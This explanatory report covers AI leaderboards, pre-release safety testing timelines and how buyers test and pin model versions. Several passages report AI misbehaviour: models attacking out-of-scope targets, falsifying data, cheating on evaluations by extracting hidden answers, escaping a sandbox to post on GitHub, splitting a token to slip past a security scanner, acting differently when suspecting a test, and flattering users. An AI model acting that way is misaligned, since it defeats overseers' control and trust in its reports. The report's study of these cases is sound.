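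A model's settings also affect its score. Many models can spend more or less computing power on a problem, and vendors want to show what a model can do with plenty. In November 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of freelance work, using a high-effort setting. That was honest, because Anthropic named the setting and customers can choose it too. But a customer who picks a lower setting to save money should expect worse results, and a one-line leaderboard entry may not mention which setting was used.

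### Paying for the measured task

Rankings can distort vendors' work even when vendors don't cheat. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

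If the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, the best bonus for each extra unit of the first task is:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further work on the unmeasured task rises. If the tasks don't compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is zero and the bonus should equal the full value, B₁. The more they compete, the smaller the bonus should be. When they do compete and the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the employer should pay no bonus, even though it can measure the first task perfectly.

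A made-up example shows what happens when the market rewards benchmark performance too heavily. Suppose an AI developer has 100 engineers, with a working on benchmark performance and b on reliability. Performance is √a and reliability is √b, so each extra engineer adds less than the one before. Customers value both equally and would do best with 50 engineers on each. But if sales respond three times as strongly to performance as to reliability, the developer maximises 3√a + √b and assigns 90 engineers to performance and ten to reliability. Compared with an even split, the benchmark score rises by 34%, so the product appears to have improved on the leaderboard, but reliability falls by 55% and the product is worth 11% less to customers. The company would need 25 more engineers, at the same 90/10 split, to make up the loss.

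Buyers of AI differ from the employer in this model because no single buyer sets the bonus. Customers who use a model every day also notice some failures that leaderboards miss, and may stop buying it. This discourages common faults more than rare ones. A customer will quickly discover that a model formats dates badly, but might use it for a year without learning that its safeguards are easy to bypass.

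The result also depends on the tasks competing with each other. If better reasoning both raises benchmark scores and prevents mistakes, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding one improves the other. Much of AI development probably works this way. The conflict is stronger for work that doesn't raise benchmark scores, such as checking a finished model for dangerous abilities, and stronger still when that work would delay the release.

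### Whether the top-ranked model does more useful work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21%. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 174 and 169.

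The model with a five-point lead on the index therefore did twice as much successful work. This is consistent with Epoch AI's formula, under which a five-point lead can raise a model's expected score from 21% to 41% on a benchmark that separates models about as sharply as ARC-AGI does. The index ranked the two models correctly, but a buyer who assumed that a small gap in scores meant a small gap in usefulness would have been wrong.

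For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index, so a buyer who relied on the index would have had little reason to prefer either. On the work tasks, however, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

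All six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Few benchmarks test these abilities, since a question with one correct answer doesn't require a model to decide which findings matter.

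The result shows that two models tied on a broad index can still differ enough to decide a purchase. It doesn't show that OpenAI tuned GPT-6.2 Astra to benchmarks, because two models can have the same average and be good at different things. The tasks also came from a single research organisation, so a law firm or a hospital might find a smaller gap, or find that OpenAI's model was better.

### Why buyers still have reason to look

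Rankings measure progress more reliably over longer periods. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, from 2.5% of projects completed in October 2025. The top score on Epoch AI's index also rose steadily over that time. Lucky variants or memorised answers can't explain nearly that much progress, but either could explain the difference between two leading models in the same month.

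Leaderboards are also better than much of what would replace them. A vendor giving a sales demonstration chooses the task, prepares the answer and need not mention failed attempts. A public benchmark gives every vendor the same questions, costs the buyer nothing, and lets a little-known developer show that its model is as good as a famous developer's. Outsiders can also check a public benchmark. Singh and colleagues could audit Arena partly because Arena published so much of its data, and OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public.

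A ranking is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist. A buyer can reasonably drop a model that is 200 points behind the leader on Arena, because no plausible amount of private testing would close that gap. When models are within 20 or 30 points of each other, the buyer should ignore their order and compare them on price and on a sample of its own work.

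## What shorter schedules do to testing before release

Outside testers whose access dates are public have mostly had between three days and four weeks with a frontier model before its release. Some could not reach a conclusion in that time. But access periods did not shrink steadily as releases became more frequent, and nobody has shown that buyers' demands caused a particular cut in testing.

### From the first tests to the system card

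Pre-deployment testing usually starts with automated evaluations. The developer gives the model thousands of questions and simulated tasks, and software or another AI model grades the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of AI. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. More computing power speeds up these tests because many tasks can run at the same time.

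Experts then try to make the model fail, a practice known as red-teaming. Some of this work needs calendar time. When OpenAI's security staff had Astra attack a widely used browser, it took 29 hours to break through the defences. The staff then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. A company can run several attempts at once, but it can't correct a mistake until somebody notices it. Each attempt also lasts longer as models take on longer tasks.

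Third-party evaluators bring methods the developer may lack, and they have less stake in a good result. SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology, Irregular tested its hacking ability, and four private companies tried to bypass its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a new test after other models attacked real open-source projects. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercises might be simulated. When OpenAI released the model, AISI was still investigating whether this affected its behaviour.

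After a developer fixes faults by training the model further or adding filters, it needs to test the final version, because a fix can cause new problems. Outside testers may have to repeat their work too, since they often start with a checkpoint, a copy saved during training. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, received a first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second was final, then warned a day later that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

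The last step is the system card, the developer's published account of the tests, risks and safeguards. People have to write and check it, and outside testers who have signed confidentiality agreements may need the developer's approval for what they publish. OpenAI published Astra's card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. A hospital that read the card that day would have seen the wrong health scores, which OpenAI corrected later that month because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. It also removed a chart that it thought was confusing.

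### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but some people testing its newer models had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called this "reckless".

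A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. That would fit the fault-discovery curve, in which testers keep finding faults for months, but more and more slowly.

The newspaper also questioned what OpenAI was testing. The company had promised to train special versions of its models to see how much they could help someone do harm, for example by misusing biology. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the finished model.

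OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said no standard required it to train special versions for testing and that it described its methods openly.

Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same newspaper and its unnamed sources. METR's records partly support the story. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. But METR had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released days after the story appeared. Other testers may have had much less time.

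The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the change somewhat. The six months covered the whole testing programme, while the "days" were the time individual testers had with a model. GPT-4 was probably a bigger advance over its predecessor than most later releases were, so it needed more new testing.

### How long outside testers have had

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collected access dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model drafted the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so the rows below that rely only on this list are less certain. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also gives the date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a comparison of companies' testing.

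| Model | Released | Tester | Time with the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Future of Life Institute |
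| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

Some rows count the days between first access and release, while others count only the days of active testing. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work on o3, whereas METR gives three weeks. Many developers publish no dates, so the models listed may not be typical.

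METR's testing windows for OpenAI's models make the fairest comparison over time, because the tester and the developer stay the same. These windows lengthened from six days for o1-preview to four weeks for GPT-5. Over roughly the same period, by Segreto's count, OpenAI's average release interval halved. More frequent releases therefore don't have to mean less time for outside testers. Anthropic's record with AISI looks worse, because the testing window shrank from about a week for two models in 2025 to three working days for Claude Opus 4.6.

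Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 met the standard in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which considers at least 20 working days of testing appropriate for most serious risks. Two other companies told the Future of Life Institute that they had allowed similar or longer periods, with Google DeepMind reporting three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither named the testers, so outsiders can't check either answer.

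Testers also can't always make full use of the days they have access. They told Axios in July 2026 that several organisations often had to share one connection with a usage cap (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A week of access might therefore allow only two or three days' worth of experiments.

### What testers could not establish in time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer access to a model lets evaluators design tests specifically for it, find errors in those tests and run them again. This makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that isn't there. Longer access also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

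Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, has twice run short of time. It received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and indicated that it had even less time than that for testing. According to miclchen, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

Apollo had enough time to run a large experiment on GPT-6 Astra but not to interpret the results confidently. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts at a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at a high reasoning setting, Astra said in about 41% of samples that it might be taking a test, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use. Given this possibility and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour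 was not substantial evidence about the model either way.

More days would not solve every problem. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tests so often, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the answer, that the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered neither figure reliable, although other evidence suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also warned that testers cannot tell whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring without deep access to its internal systems, which a month of API access would not provide.

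Outsiders can keep testing a model after its release, and they do find problems. Five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But public versions can be harder to test than private ones. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's filters blocked some test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

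### When good scores outweighed testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's account of the decision describes a failure of judgement more than a shortage of time. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both produced good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery with which to measure the problem. The company released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

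OpenAI had also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and thought this might have contributed to the problem. Arena's votes carry a similar risk, since visitors may also prefer answers that agree with them. A longer test might have produced more evidence of flattery, but this would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to act on it. The company later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the other scores were good.

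### Late system cards and rivals' releases

Some developers have released a model before publishing its system card, or without publishing one at all. OpenAI launched its research agent, Deep Research, on 2 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February. Google made a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its model card. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro.

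A late card doesn't prove that testing was late, because a company may finish testing and then take weeks to write up the results. Google had also labelled its preview experimental. But many customers move to a new model within weeks, as Anthropic's did with Claude Sonnet 4, so some will have already switched by the time a card appears three weeks after release.

Competitors can influence safety more directly through a clause OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

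One argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less if criminals can use an equally capable model without them. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it would be deciding while a competitor's model was already on sale. The clause does not mention how many days testing should take, but a developer that needed fewer safeguards before release would have less to build and test.

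### Whether faster testing can make up for lost time

Automation is the best reason to think that a short schedule can still be thorough. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on one A100 chip, which 10,000 such chips could complete in 20 hours. OpenAI's searches found new ways to get help with writing attacks, which the company then tried to block. The four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This comparison favors the automated search, because much of OpenAI's internal work relied on the model's private reasoning and internal safeguard policies.

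AI can also reduce how much people have to read. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor checked 385 attempts for cheating and flagged 27, of which human reviewers confirmed 14. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how a similar review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

How much time automation saves depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose a developer spends 24 days on testing: two on automated tests, ten on expert attacks, five on fixes, two on repeating the automated tests and five on having experts check the final version. Making the automated tests ten times faster saves only 3.6 days. If automated attackers also did half of the experts' work, the developer would save another 7.5 days and could finish in about 13. This second saving is safe only if the automated attackers find the same faults the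 experts would have.

Developers also have reason to spend less time testing small updates. Charnock and colleagues think limited access may be enough for a minor update, but suggest deeper access for a large jump in ability. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model than Astra. It skipped the biology tests for the most dangerous level of ability because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the level beneath. This seems sensible, since a weaker model is unlikely to pass a harder test.

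But a small change in ability can come with a large change in behaviour, as it did in the GPT-4o update. Small improvements also add up. Ten updates that each improve a dangerous ability by 5% leave the model 63% better at it than the original. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it could miss the total increase, so it needs to run the full set of tests from time to time, even if no single update seems to require them.

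Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI found this in 2026 with an internal model designed to work on one problem for long periods. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them on GitHub instead. On another task, it split a password-like token in two to get past a security scanner. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed such behaviour. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before letting staff use the model again.

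OpenAI takes this as a reason to release models in stages, starting with a small group and close monitoring. It supports watching how people use a model but does little to justify a short schedule. The staged trial worked because OpenAI limited access and gave itself time to respond. A company that released a similar model to millions of people on the first day would learn about the same failures from its customers.

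Testing before public release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before any customer used it. Earlier testing would also leave less testing for the final weeks, although the finished model would still need checks.

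Periodic reviews do not depend on release dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. A test of one model just before its release would probably not have covered how the company used and monitored all its agents.

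Reviews at fixed times can miss models released between them. Between METR's first exercise and its second, which ran from August to October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR may have seen early versions of some of these, since it had access to unreleased models. But its separate review of a February risk report from Anthropic covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

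METR still evaluates individual models as well as running periodic exercises. It saved some effort when testing GPT-5.6 Sol by reusing part of the questionnaire from its first periodic exercise. It also published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, while its second periodic exercise was under way, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

### Whether buyers caused the cuts

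The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was speeding up to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They did not say how much of that pressure came from competition for business customers. No published source measures how much any purchasing criterion has shortened testing. To measure this, a researcher would need a developer's testing plans from before and after a customer asked for an earlier release, and developers keep such plans private.

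Testers have also lost access for reasons that may have little to do with speed. Ticong (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which might explain the decision, although AISI was able to test the previous model under similar restrictions.

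Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testers get short windows and limited access because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". If Chan is right, persuading buyers to wait longer for new models would not by itself give these testers more time.

In August, OpenAI postponed Astra's release over safety concerns and used some of the delay to strengthen its safeguards and security, but Apollo still had only three days with the model. OpenAI had restricted access to Astra even for its own staff, which may have made it harder to give outsiders access earlier.

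## Buying for reliability and a stable version

Buyers can test a model on their own work and stay on the version that passed, though they can't give outside testers more time with it. A few hundred tasks are enough to find large differences between models and to rule out common failures. Staying on one version is harder. Some named models stay available for more than two years and others for about eight weeks, depending on the vendor and how the buyer purchases access. An old version may also be easier to attack than its successor.

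### Building a private test

A company that wants an AI agent to process its suppliers' invoices could test it on a random sample of last quarter's invoices and a separate batch of difficult ones, such as handwritten bills and invoices in foreign currencies. The random sample shows how often the agent will fail in ordinary use, and the difficult batch covers cases that the sample would mostly miss. The company should score the two separately, since mixing them would make the failure rate look higher than it would be in practice.

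The company should keep these tasks private so that vendors can't train on them. The vendor's servers still receive every task the company sends, but the company can keep the correct answers to itself, ask for a contract term that bars the vendor from training on its data, and replace some of the tasks each year. It should also store the test in its own files. In June 2026, OpenAI told customers who ran tests in its Evals tool to move them elsewhere, because it would close the tool on 30 November.

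Before running any model, the company needs to set minimum acceptable results, so that a manager can't lower them later for a favourite vendor. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. An agent that reads invoices very accurately but sometimes breaks the company's payment rules should fail, and an average could hide those violations.

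Graders should not know which model wrote each answer. They should also record how serious each failure is, because a more accurate model can be a worse purchase if its errors are more expensive. Suppose model A gets 3% of invoices wrong, always by leaving a field blank, which a clerk can fix for $2. Model B gets only 1% wrong, but half of its errors send money to the wrong supplier, at an average cost of $400, and the rest are blank fields. Over 1,000 invoices, A's errors cost $60 and B's cost about $2,010.

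### Success on every attempt

A model can give a different answer each time it receives the same task, so one successful trial is weak evidence that it is reliable. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. In the test, one AI model plays a customer, and the model being tested plays a customer service agent who has to follow company rules. Software then checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail part of the test was below 25%.

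If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass^k is p multiplied by itself k times:

| Success on one attempt | All of 3 | All of 8 | All of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 43% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 74% |

For a company that uses a model to run a report every day, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would increase the share of months without failures from almost none to about three in four, even though the gain looks modest on a leaderboard.

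The table assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If a model always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 90%, not 43%. Real results usually fall between the two, so a buyer has to run the tasks repeatedly instead of calculating pass^k from an average score.

Recent models show both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents three attempts at each analytical task and divided the tasks into groups called "go", "divert" and "stop". GPT-6 Astra was completely steady on the "stop" tasks, either succeeding on all three attempts at a task or failing all three. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got a task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. Those failures kept recurring, so another try would have helped little.

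*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. A buyer could automate the tasks the agent always solves, leave the ones it never solves to staff, and have somebody check every result for the ones it sometimes solves. Using the agent for this last group may save the least money, since checking an answer can take almost as long as producing one.

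Buyers can't run a task forever, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds c times in n runs, the usual estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of k-run groups that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight has no failures, so pass^8 is about 2.2%.

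*AgentWorld* (2026) uses this example and concludes that eight users in a row would have a 2.2% chance of a good experience. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance is higher, at 17%. The formula is correct on average, but for a single task with ten runs it can only give 100%, 20%, 2.2% or zero. A buyer should therefore average the results over many tasks or choose a smaller k.

An agent's steps and costs can also vary between runs, even when it succeeds every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures both kinds of variation. An agent might, for example, pay every invoice correctly but verify the supplier's bank details only on some runs. The company's auditors would object to that even though no payment had gone wrong yet.

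Vendors often publish scores without any of this information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs on each of 500 tasks, criticizes related studies for relying too often on a single run and too rarely reporting how many runs they used. Buyers can ask vendors how many runs their scores are based on.

### How many tasks a buyer needs

If a model completes 300 runs without a failure, the buyer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without one. If there is one failure, the buyer needs about 475 runs in total to support the same claim.

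The 300 runs should come from 300 different tasks. If the company runs 30 invoices ten times each without a failure, it has learned that the agent handles those 30 well. But the agent could still get up to 9.5% of the company's other invoices wrong every time.

Comparing two good models takes many more tasks. Suppose one model's true success rate is 85% and the other's is 88%. If each model gets its own random sample of tasks, the buyer needs about 2,000 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. About 200 tasks per model are enough to tell 80% from 90%.

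A buyer can test fewer tasks by giving both models the same ones and looking only at those where the results differ. If the better model alone succeeds on 6% of tasks and the worse model alone on 3%, about 780 tasks are enough to detect the difference, instead of 2,000. This works only if the models tend to fail on the same tasks, and would save nothing if their failures were unrelated.

When each task is run several times, the buyer can also compare the number of successes per task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired results. The test can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two, even if the model never succeeds in all three.

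Even 780 tasks may be too many for a small buyer. If marking each answer takes ten minutes, comparing two models would take 260 hours of staff time. A company that can't justify that much time should treat models three points apart as tied, and choose between them on price or on how serious their failures are. A smaller test can still detect the larger gaps in real work that public rankings sometimes miss.

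### What an update costs

A buyer has to repeat at least some of this testing whenever the model changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) gave an early demonstration by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. A major reason was that the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could have deleted the marks in seconds, but software that ran the answers automatically would have broken. The June version also did worse at recognising prime numbers, while GPT-3.5 got better at it over the same months.

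Newer models can cause the same trouble. baeke.info (2026), summarising Microsoft's advice on changing models, warns that a replacement can write longer summaries, omit fields from structured data or use its tools in a different order. Nothing crashes and the error rate stays flat, so users may notice the change before the company's monitoring detects it. In a Google forum post, *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, one business customer wrote that even small changes put its whole system at risk, because the system used a model's output as a strict criterion for decisions. The customer had built the system on a preview version, which vendors advise against.

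Vendors also remove controls. Many developers lower a setting called temperature to make a model's answers less random. Google declared the setting obsolete in July 2026, and for its recent models Anthropic now rejects requests that change it. A company that relied on temperature has to find another way to keep answers consistent, then rerun its tests.

Legal approvals can take longer to redo than software. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the maker of a family wellness app said it had to process its data in Canada. Google had announced that it would limit access to the app's model in October 2026, but the recommended replacements seemed to run only outside Canada. The maker had also seen two different October dates in Google's email and documentation. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that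 a suitable newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, became available in Canada on 9 November, 20 days after the later date.

Suppose a company needs six weeks to check a new model. The median leader on Epoch AI's index stays in first place for about seven weeks, so a company that started checking on release day could expect to use the model for about one week before another took first place. If it tried to follow every change of leader, it would spend about 45 weeks of the year checking, compared with six if it changed model once a year. Buyers who check models before using them therefore get very little from a model's place at the top.

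### How long a version lasts

Version pinning means staying on one fixed version until the customer chooses to change or the vendor retires it. Retirement terms differ a great deal.

| Vendor | Notice | Typical life | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for standard models, with exceptions | 16 months for GPT-5 | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | About a year or slightly more | Requests fail |
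| Google, developer API | 2 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | 9 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | Google redirects requests to a newer model |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | 18 months, or 12 for some models | Upgrade or failure, depending on the customer's setting and type of deployment |
| Amazon | 6 months or 45 days | Varies by model | Requests fail |

OpenAI generally promises the most notice. In June 2026 it gave customers exactly six months' notice that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. It can give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. Customers who need a model for longer can ask to pay for dedicated capacity, which in some cases keeps the model running after its shutdown date.

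Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. In June 2025 it gave 189 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 3, but its announcements in 2026 each gave 60 to 62 days. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. With 60 days' notice, a company that starts a six-week check on the day of the announcement finishes with 18 days to spare.

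Customers who request a specific model version through Google's developer API may get a different one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In October, Google also introduced Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices, Google announced on 1 December that it would redirect Argon requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Carbon costs the same per token but can use more tokens on complex tasks, so some customers may get higher bills and slower answers. A year earlier, the earliest shutdown dates listed in Google's *Gemini deprecations* were about a year after release.

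Redirecting requests to another model keeps customers' software running, which suits a chatbot that answers casual questions. But a company that uses a model to approve payments would be better off if its requests failed, because otherwise a model it has never tested would start making those decisions without any error to alert the company.

Google Cloud keeps models available for longer than Google's developer API does. It still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported on 16 November, more than five weeks after the developer API had replaced it. Requests to a retired model normally fail, but Google Cloud announces a retirement date only after it has released the next stable version. A buyer who wants a stable version of Gemini therefore has good reason to buy it through Google Cloud.

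Microsoft's terms are the easiest to plan around because the company sets a model's retirement date at launch and grants no extensions. But it chooses the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, since an earlier choice might no longer be the best model when customers have to move. Customers who reserve computing capacity get about 30 days to test the replacement in their own region, which is too short for a six-week check.

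Some of Microsoft's other customers get even less opportunity to test a new version before they are moved to it. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded ordinary regional deployments to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available as a regional deployment in any of the eight regions. Customers could have tested it beforehand only through another type of deployment. Microsoft's government clouds typically offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. Public agencies can therefore have less time to test than companies do, even though their approvals are often the slowest.

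Amazon has made its terms more flexible and less predictable. In *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS promises that older models will stay on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, for at least 12 months. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS gives the terms on a separate card for each model. It has set no minimum period for GPT-6.1 Sol, which is subject to OpenAI's terms. Customers may lose access to a model during its notice period if they don't use it for 15 days, so a company that uses AI only for its month-end accounts could lose access between one month and the next.

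A model's retirement date can depend on the seller as well as the developer. In June 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on Azure on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's shutdown date. A buyer should therefore put the retirement date in its contract with whichever company it pays, rather than rely on the developer's website.

### Paying for long-term support

A long-term support version is one that the vendor promises to keep available and maintain for a stated period. Such versions are common in ordinary software. Long-term releases of the Ubuntu operating system, for example, get five years of standard security updates. AI vendors have barely begun to offer anything similar.

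In March, GitHub (2026) announced the first long-term support model for its Copilot coding assistant. It promised business customers that GPT-5.3-Codex would stay available for 12 months from its launch, until 4 February 2027, to give them time for security and safety reviews. GitHub recommended the model by citing how much of the model's code survived in customers' projects. This is a better measure of reliability than a leaderboard rank, although GitHub gave no figure.

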